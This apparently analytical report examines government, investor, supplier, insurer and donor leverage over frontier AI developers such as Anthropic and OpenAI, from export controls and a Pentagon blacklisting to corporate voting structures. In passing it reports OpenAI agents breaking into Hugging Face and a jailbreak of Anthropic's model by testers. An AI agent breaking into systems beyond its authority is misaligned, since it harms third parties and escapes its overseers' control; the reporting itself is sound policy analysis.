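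Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in the order. Lutnick cited a regulation (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to all foreign nationals. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. He also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

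Even if the models qualify as controlled technology, Anthropic probably does not export them when somebody asks Fable a question. American rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But a customer in Paris, or a French customer in Boston, sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

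The department's best reply is probably that a foreign company could gain some of Fable's abilities without stealing the weights. It could use distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The essay compares this to reverse-engineering software. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, but the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison helps Anthropic, though distilling a model may be much easier than recovering source code.

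Other laws are no better suited. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but Congress has barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The department could have used a formal export category for model weights, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that created it.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which probably removed much of the reason for a court to rule. Anthropic had complied at once. A legally doubtful order can work when the company can't wait for a ruling, and a company that expects to deal with the same officials at its next release has another reason not to sue.

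In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked the department for its technical evidence, its criteria for lifting the order, and whether it had held other models to the same standard. They also asked whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute sets for controlling emerging technology. Kessler told the House committee in July that the department's letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Two of the four members, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, went on to sponsor the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

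### The Pentagon's blacklist

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and they can use their spending as leverage. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the company was the first frontier developer to deploy models on classified government networks. It eventually agreed to drop all its usage restrictions for the military except those against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons.

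In January 2026 the secretary of defence, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate it a "supply chain risk". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the main dates from the later court opinion.

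Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their Pentagon work. The government had never applied this label to an American company. Anthropic has said it lost billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

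The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about whether a supplier may rule out a use that the law allows. Neither described the dispute as one over a planned military operation. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, must make operational decisions. He said the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and that current AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

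Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The first law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that a company openly enforcing its contract terms in good faith doesn't fit that definition. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim". The officials' first announcements had barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, which went far beyond protecting military systems.

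The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The court also rejected Anthropic's claims about free speech and due process.

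Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority's reading could cover every frontier developer, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Training a model not to help with nerve agents changes its design in the same sense as ruling out autonomous weapons does. FASCSA also requires the secretary to find that excluding a product is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but courts usually defer to the military on those judgements. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while the case went on, it weighed the "risk of financial harm to a single private company"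 against interference in an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The two rulings leave the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but the D.C. Circuit's decision doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which could put the case before the full D.C. Circuit. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

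### Investigations and emergency orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*.

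The investigation could therefore give officials information that no embedded evaluator can compel OpenAI to provide. The FTC chooses its own witnesses, while OpenAI may decide which employees Apollo's team can interview. An FTC investigator who learned of the agents' messages in May could question a manager under oath about who had seen them and what that person did next.

The FTC has less power over what a developer does afterwards. It can sue a company that misled customers about safety or failed to take reasonable precautions, and it has brought such cases over poor data security. Settlements in those cases have often required outside security assessments every two years for 20 years. An AI company under a similar settlement would have to pay for regular assessments and could not cancel them. But the agency can't order a developer to stop a training run without a court's help, and it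 would have to connect the run to consumers, which is difficult for a model that only the developer's staff use.

In theory, the Defense Production Act could go further. It lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence, and the government used it during the Covid pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. In February, Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. A senior defence official told Axios that the idea was to force the company to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs "without any safeguards" (*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026).

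It isn't clear that the act allows this. Requiring Anthropic to supply the Claude it already sells would resemble an order for ventilators, but requiring it to retrain Claude without restrictions would force it to make a product it doesn't offer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thinks the answer depends on the exact demand and that the act's ambiguities help both sides. According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the threat when it chose the designation, so no court had to decide.

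The act could also serve safety. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to require developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests, until Trump revoked the order in 2025. A later president could presumably try to reinstate the requirement, which would apply to a developer much earlier than an export control does.

| Power | What it can compel | Used or only discussed |
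| --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls | A licence before foreign nationals use a model | Used against Anthropic for 18 days; courts have not settled whether they cover cloud access |
| Procurement rules | Removal of a product from Pentagon systems and contractors' work on them | Used against Anthropic; one designation struck down, one upheld |
| FTC investigation | Records and sworn testimony; changes in conduct through a settlement or court order | Demands for records and testimony issued |
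| Defense Production Act | Priority for defence orders; possibly reports on training or changes to a model | Used for reporting under Biden; threatened against Anthropic |
| Sanctions law | Possibly limits on foreign use of a model | Discussed by lawyers |

### From power to safety

These cases show that the American government can badly hurt a frontier developer without a new law. It is less clear whether the government can make one safer, because officials can use the same powers for whatever purpose they choose. In February the administration punished Anthropic for refusing to remove restrictions on Claude. In June it shut Anthropic's customers out because it thought the restrictions were too weak.

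The two demands are consistent, because in both the government wanted the final say over who could use Claude and for what. The first concerned what the military could do with it, and the second what strangers could do with it. Giving the government that say will sometimes make the public safer, but outsiders who want more caution are relying on officials to want it too and to know where it is needed.

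Defenders of the government can make a serious argument from democracy, since voters did not elect Amodei and can't remove him. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates an operational risk, even if the supplier means no harm. If Claude refused a task halfway through a military operation because Anthropic's limits differed slightly from the Pentagon's, the company's good faith would not help the commander. Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation, but it agrees that Claude raises some reliability concerns for the government.

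Defenders of the Fable order can say that officials faced a possible threat to banks and power grids and could not wait for certainty. The order was temporary, its burden fell mostly on one company and its customers, and Anthropic afterward had a better filter and closer ties to government testers. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access itself.

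I find the argument about war convincing as a reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but much less convincing as a reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude to design a civilian airliner, as the original announcements seemed to do. Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them, and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model. The D.C. Circuit's majority rejected the retaliation claim, so the courts have not settled the matter. Other developers will still have noticed how the dispute hurt Anthropic, which gives the next company considering a restriction on military use a reason to keep quiet about it or leave it out.

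The argument from democracy also applies to the way officials use their powers. A law passes after public debate, and voters can read it. Lutnick's order was a private letter to one company, and the public learned its full terms only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Jones Walker, a law firm, describes the Pentagon's approach as a "72-hour ultimatum" in place of the usual rulemaking process. A person familiar with the Fable order told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". If so, developers have to guess how to get a licence.

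The guessing harms safety as well as business. The government shut down Fable because a tester had found a flaw and reported it, which is what testers should do. Amazon employees joked afterwards that their company had "snitched". If a minor finding can take a product off the market for more than two weeks, developers may become more careful about whom they invite to test their products, and testers with commercial ties to a developer may keep their findings to themselves.

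Anthropic has proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could reduce the guesswork. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria. It might score high on the third, since it seems to have needed little more than an ordinary request. The scale would not have ended the argument in June, and the company being judged is helping to write it. But Lutnick could have used it to publish a score for other experts to check.

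Much of what a developer does falls outside these powers, even when officials are well informed. The Fable order kept Anthropic's foreign staff from using the models, but its terms meant that their American colleagues could have kept using them to build the next model. Procurement rules affect a company only to the extent that it or its customers want government business.

Officials can also leave their powers unused. The government announced no comparable order against OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, although that was a real break-in and Amazon's jailbreak was a laboratory finding. There may have been good reasons for the difference. OpenAI's agents, for example, were not on public sale. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether those were the reasons. Anthropic itself has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases,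 as long as it acts under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

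## The case for pressure from investors and suppliers

Frontier developers need enormous amounts of outside money, and most of them also rent computers. Some people who want more caution think that whoever provides the money and computers can attach conditions. Just as a bank can refuse to lend to a factory that has no sprinklers, an investor could refuse to fund a developer that has no outside auditor, and a cloud provider could refuse to host a training run until the developer showed that its monitors worked. These conditions wouldn't require a new law or a court ruling, and they could apply before a project began, when changes are easiest to make.

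Investors can reach officials too, as Amazon's chief executive did before the Fable 5 order, but their main influence is over the company. Some of it comes from legal rights. Voting shares let investors elect directors, and a board seat gives an investor's representative access to confidential information and a vote on major decisions. A funding agreement can release money in stages as the company meets agreed terms. Lenders can write similar terms into a loan and demand early repayment if the company breaks them.

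Investors and suppliers also have influence that isn't written into contracts. They can decline the next funding round, hire away the company's staff or give scarce chips to a rival first. This works only while the company needs what they are withholding. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* (2024), a research proposal, suggests that investors' power varies with the company, the decision and the timescale. Companies that ignore profit tend to disappear over decades, but investors often fail to stop a company from ruining itself over a few months, as happened with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

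Lenders may have the best financial reason to want caution. A bondholder earns the same interest however capable the next model is, but loses money if an accident bankrupts the developer. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. He also points out that bonds would do no better or worse than shares if AI killed everyone, so lenders' special reason for caution applies only to lesser disasters. There is no public sign that Anthropic's lenders have asked for a safety condition.

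A company that lists its shares must disclose more, but the disclosure rules fit AI accidents badly. American rules give a listed company four business days to report a cyberattack once it decides the attack is material. These rules concern harm to the company's own systems, so they might not cover a developer whose agents broke into someone else's. Shareholders can also sue over a misleading prospectus, but it is hard to sue a company for hiding a danger it has already described. Anthropic's prospectus contained about 94 pages of risk factors, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

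### Who holds the votes

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI was still privately held then. It had started preparing for a listing in 2025, when Reuters reported that it might file in the second half of 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

Investors own much of Anthropic and OpenAI but have very little control over either company. The Anthropic rows below are based on its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the OpenAI rows are based on the terms of its October 2025 restructuring.

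| Holder | Power over the company |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's public shareholders | 49.9% of the vote on ordinary matters |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 50.1% of that vote, through one share they hold jointly |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors; no ordinary vote |
| Anthropic's business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Their special class of shares has no vote unless the law requires one |
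| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes all of OpenAI's directors |
| Microsoft, SoftBank and OpenAI's other investors | Own most of the company but cannot appoint directors |

This was deliberate. The founders' extra votes would help protect Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholders, according to two people familiar with the company's plans cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Investors also seem to have lost influence in the listing. Before it, holders of one class of shares could elect a director (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), but now the founders have the deciding vote on every seat that the trust does not fill.

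The trust is the part of this structure most relevant to safety. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, who choose a majority of the board. They can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they could replace directors who refused to dismiss him. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model.

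Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees, voting together, can overrule the trust. Employees get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trust would gain power if enough founders left. If fewer than three remained for 90 days, a 450-day transition would begin, after which the founders' special share would disappear. The trust would then keep its four seats, and public shareholders would elect the others.

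Public shareholders might have influence sooner if the founders disagreed. Each founder has one vote on how to use their joint share. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among ordinary shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. An even split is unlikely with seven founders, but if one left, a three-to-three tie over a safety proposal could let public shareholders decide the outcome.

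On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The voting structure makes the promise more believable, because shareholders can't remove him for delaying a model. But it would also protect him from shareholders who thought he was moving too fast.

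### How much Anthropic still needs investors

Anthropic is also unusually well protected against investors who withhold money. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its public offering raised about $79 billion more, and a private sale of shares to six chip and cloud companies raised another $26 billion, bringing the total to roughly $237 billion. It owes $69.8 billion on purchase and lease commitments over the next year, so it could cover more than three years of such payments without earning anything.

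However, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That is around 13 years of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz reports that it owes $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft for cloud services "regardless of actual usage". If Anthropic stopped all its work for six weeks, about $8 billion would fall due in that time.

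A pause in training would cost much less than that, because Anthropic could use the idle chips to serve customers or do safety research. But it has to keep its revenue growing fast to pay for this computing, even if no investor complains. These contracts therefore probably restrict Anthropic's choices more than its shareholders do.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The best-known use of leverage over a frontier developer took place over five days in November 2023. On 17 November, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had clear authority to do this. Microsoft had reportedly committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

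By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Microsoft said it would hire them. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

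Microsoft needed no formal power over OpenAI because it could offer the staff jobs. The employees may have had even more leverage, since Microsoft's offer would have achieved little if they had been unwilling to leave. They also had money at stake, because Sam Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

Microsoft and the employees used this leverage to try to get Altman back and keep the company intact, not to ask for safety measures. It's unclear whether they defeated an attempt to make OpenAI safer, because people still disagree about what the board was trying to do. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given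 the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. On her account, the board couldn't trust what he told it about safety, which is a safety problem even if no particular product was dangerous.

The OpenAI crisis shows that a board has little power if the staff and the main supplier can leave together. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem if its directors dismissed Amodei and Amazon or Google were willing to hire everyone who objected.

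### OpenAI's restructuring

In 2024 a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI, and the company's rules capped how much investors could earn. Those who put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

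OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have taken control away from the nonprofit. Former employees, charities and the Not For Private Gain group objected, but OpenAI had to satisfy only the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters. Both supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the nonprofit from giving up its assets for too little. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring in October.

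Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. Microsoft received about 27% of the company, the nonprofit (now called the OpenAI Foundation) about 26%, and employees and other investors the rest. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The attorneys general obtained the terms that concerned safety. These terms let the Safety and Security Committee halt a release, and they require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. OpenAI must also notify both attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance. One weakness is that nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement took effect, so they would often be overseeing themselves.

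Investors used their leverage over OpenAI to improve their returns. Their deadline probably also helped the attorneys general, who used some of their authority for safety. A long court case would have been an inconvenience to OpenAI in a normal year, but in 2025 it could have cost the company $20 billion.

SoftBank's condition also shows that such terms work. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed a funding round in which investors demanded a safety measure, but investors could use the same kind of condition to do so. For example, an investor could hold back half its money until an outside assessor confirms that the developer's monitors cover all internal use of its models.

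### Chip makers and cloud providers

A frontier developer can find a new investor more easily than a new source of compute. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures both these and many competing chips. A developer can switch from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's, but its engineers must rewrite and retest much of the software that keeps thousands of chips working together. It also needs a data centre with enough electricity, and building one takes years.

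Developers have protected themselves by using several suppliers. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and has agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller companies, Nscale and Lambda. A single supplier could disrupt Anthropic's plans but probably could not stop them. If the suppliers jointly refused to serve a developer, they might break competition law.

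They also have little reason to refuse. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. A year later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC were the six companies that bought shares in the private sale. If Anthropic trains fewer models, these companies lose as both suppliers and shareholders.

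Governments could require suppliers to take steps they won't take voluntarily. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises two of the main proposals. Egan and Heim want American cloud providers to verify who their largest AI customers are, much as banks must check who opens an account. Heim and colleagues go further and suggest that providers secure powerful systems, keep records, verify customers' claims and help enforce the rules.

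Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips for 90 days, each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the customer uses about 40% of that capacity, as might happen in practice. The provider can multiply these numbers to estimate that the run could total about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, more than the 10^26 threshold in California's law. It could then confirm who the customer is and report the run to a regulator, without reading any of the customer's data or code. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines for foreign customers, but did not finalize it before the Biden administration ended.

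The method has obvious gaps. A customer could split the work between two providers, and each would count 0.8 × 10^26 operations and report nothing. Google has its own data centres, so it would have to report on itself. A state with its own chips would not need a foreign provider.

Developers can also make a model more capable after they have trained it. Ansari points out that an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train into one model might take only 10^24 in another that can reason for longer or make many attempts at each problem. The second model would fall far below the threshold. Providers could try to monitor how customers use models instead, but they would have to sort through huge numbers of small requests, and this would affect privacy much more.

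Open models weaken the proposal further, because anyone with suitable hardware can run one and remove its safeguards without a cloud provider knowing. If these models become capable enough to do serious harm, checks on cloud customers will miss many of the people who might misuse them. Regulators could still learn something about the leading companies from the checks, because training the most capable models still takes a very large number of chips. So suppliers are more useful for overseeing a few frontier developers than for controlling everyone who might misuse AI.

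### Insurers

Insurers often make risky businesses safer by inspecting the premises, charging more for bad practices and sometimes refusing cover. An insurer could do the same for AI developers, for example by giving a discount to those that let outsiders test their safeguards. Directors usually want insurance against lawsuits, which would give the insurer some leverage even over a rich company.

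Pressure from insurers works best for losses that they can estimate and afford. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the company to get insurance, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by International Business Times. Insurers might therefore improve how developers handle data leaks and faulty products, while leaving the worst accidents uninsured. A government could require developers to carry cover for those accidents, but only if an insurer were willing to sell it.

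### Why investors might make things worse

Some critics think that more power for investors would make AI less safe. Their argument has four premises:

1. Staying at the frontier costs more than anyone except profit-seeking investors and large technology companies will pay.
2. These backers prefer a developer that puts profit first, because one that might shelve an expensive model for safety reasons is a worse investment.
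3. A developer that disappoints its backers loses money and compute to a rival, and its staff follow.
4. Speed brings profits sooner, while investors bear only a small part of the cost of a disaster.

If all this is true, only companies that put profit first will remain at the frontier, whatever their charters promise, and a trust or foundation will last only until it gets in the way of profit. Outsiders should then stop trying to improve how the companies govern themselves and work on laws instead.

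Frontier AI development has become too expensive for anyone but investors to fund. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. In May 2026 the company raised $65 billion, more than 500 times as much, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Few individuals could lead a round of that size, however much they cared about safety.

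The claim that investors reject cautious companies is weaker. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its public mission might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, and investors still paid more for the shares than the company had first asked. They may not have taken the warning very seriously. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too, and that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI.

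Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next model in November, and on the day of the listing Amodei promised to pace training for "as long as is necessary". Investors will tolerate some caution from a company growing this quickly, but nobody knows whether they would tolerate a year of it.

The third premise, that backers can easily replace a developer that disappoints them, fits OpenAI in 2023 better than Anthropic in 2026. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers immediately. Anthropic has enough cash to disappoint investors for a long time, but not enough to pay for all the computing it has ordered.

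The remaining claim is that investors profit from speed and escape most of the losses from a disaster. People usually reply that courts will make developers pay for the harm they cause, that customers will punish a reckless company, and that the largest shareholders own so much of the economy that a disaster would hurt them too.

Courts can make developers pay for ordinary harm. In July 2026 a court approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose work it had used. That is less than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in the following quarter, but enough for managers to notice. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is also suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A victory could change how investors value a dangerous model before it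 hurts anyone.

Liability becomes a weaker deterrent as the potential harm grows, because shareholders can't lose more than they have invested. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion could add $50 billion to its value by releasing a model early, but the release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage and bankrupting the company. The expected damage is $100 billion, twice the gain, so the release is a bad idea overall. But the shareholders' expected loss is only 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion, so on average they come out $35 billion ahead.

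Reputation has a similar problem. A company that fears losing customers will try to avoid embarrassing accidents, but its shareholders can lose no more than their investment, even if an accident is large enough to destroy the company. Customers also tend to react after an accident, when it is too late to prevent the harm that model caused.

### Shareholders who own a bit of everything

Pension funds and index funds should see the gamble differently, because they own shares in thousands of companies. Suppose half of the $10 trillion in damage falls on other listed companies. A 1% chance of that raises the expected loss by $50 billion, to $65 billion. Shareholders who owned an equal slice of every company would therefore lose $15 billion on average and should vote against the early release. They would still be ignoring the other half of the damage, which falls on everyone else.

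Diversified owners don't always benefit from caution. If the early model made other companies more productive, the funds would profit from that as well and might want it released sooner. Before pressing for caution, a fund would have to believe the danger was real and know enough about the particular model to tell whether releasing it early was a bad gamble. Fund managers usually have far less information about a model than an embedded evaluator does.

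Index funds may soon own a large stake in Anthropic, which could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index once its shares have traded for 15 days. The funds can't sell those shares in protest while Anthropic remains in the index, so they would have to rely on persuasion and votes. But Anthropic's founders can outvote them, as can the founders of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Shareholders have voted on AI at other companies, but the best-known proposals have been about disclosure rather than loss of control. In December 2023, about 21% of votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. At Apple two months later, 37.5% supported a request from the union federation AFL-CIO for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. Both proposals failed, though 37.5% is high enough that managers would normally want to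 know the reasons for it.

Anthropic's new shareholders will have to wait to try something similar. Under the federal rules in force in 2025, a shareholder had to own at least $25,000 of stock for a year, or smaller amounts for longer, before putting a proposal to a vote. Under those rules, nobody who bought shares at the listing could file a proposal until November 2027.

When they do, they could borrow questions from Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want investors as well as developers to say publicly who can stop a dangerous project. An acceptable answer would name a person, give a date and a number, and describe a stop that somebody has used or tested. A large investor could ask for the same answers now, as a condition of a funding round. That would probably work better at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because OpenAI is likely to need new money sooner. Its losses deepened in the second quarter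 of 2026 while Anthropic made a small operating profit, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*.

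## The case for grants and political funding

No philanthropist can outspend the investors behind Anthropic or OpenAI, but donors can pay for work that investors have little reason to fund. A developer gains little from an evaluator who might delay its product, and a company that pays for safety research usually can't stop its rivals from using the results. Supporters of this kind of funding therefore want donors to back independent evaluators, safety researchers, policy experts and public campaigns.

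A grant of this kind changes a developer's decision only if somebody else acts on the work it funds. Evaluators need a manager or an official to take their findings seriously. Safety researchers need a developer to adopt their methods, which is most likely when the methods are cheap. Policy experts need a legislator to take up their proposals, as the policy group Fathom did for its idea of independent verification. Campaigners have the least direct route, because they have to persuade voters, who then have to persuade politicians.

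A donor can skip most of these steps by paying the developer directly in return for a say in its decisions. One large donor tried this with OpenAI.

### A board seat for $30 million

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker that has been funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and press for more alignment research and more analysis of future policy problems.

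Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" its partnership with OpenAI. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI could matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also expected that being close to OpenAI would help it respond to events nobody could predict in 2017.

Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grant partly by whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but it is hard to name one. Karnofsky had a strong formal position, since he was one of only four directors after Elon Musk left in early 2018, as OpenAI announced at the time. Directors can also have influence without a vote, because an executive may drop a plan he expects them to oppose. But Open Philanthropy's financial leverage shrank quickly. It was giving OpenAI $10 million a year, and in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion.

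Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Loeber infers in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that Karnofsky picked Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, as his replacement. A commenter on the timeline replies that the right to a seat had expired after three years, so Karnofsky could have recommended Toner but not appointed her.

If he did recommend her, the grant may have had its largest effect in November 2023, two years after he left. Toner was one of the four directors, out of six, who voted to dismiss Sam Altman. If an ally of Altman had held her seat, the vote might have been tied. But Microsoft and the staff got the decision reversed in five days, and Toner lost her seat.

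Critics think the grant did harm because it gave money and respectability to a company that went on to speed up AI development. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have existed anyway and would probably have looked for its next investors sooner. That is plausible, but Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI says it received in donations as a nonprofit.

A board seat can also restrict what a donor does elsewhere. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy resigned from Anthropic's board because the role conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. A donor who wants strict laws may be better off without a seat.

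### METR's $71 million

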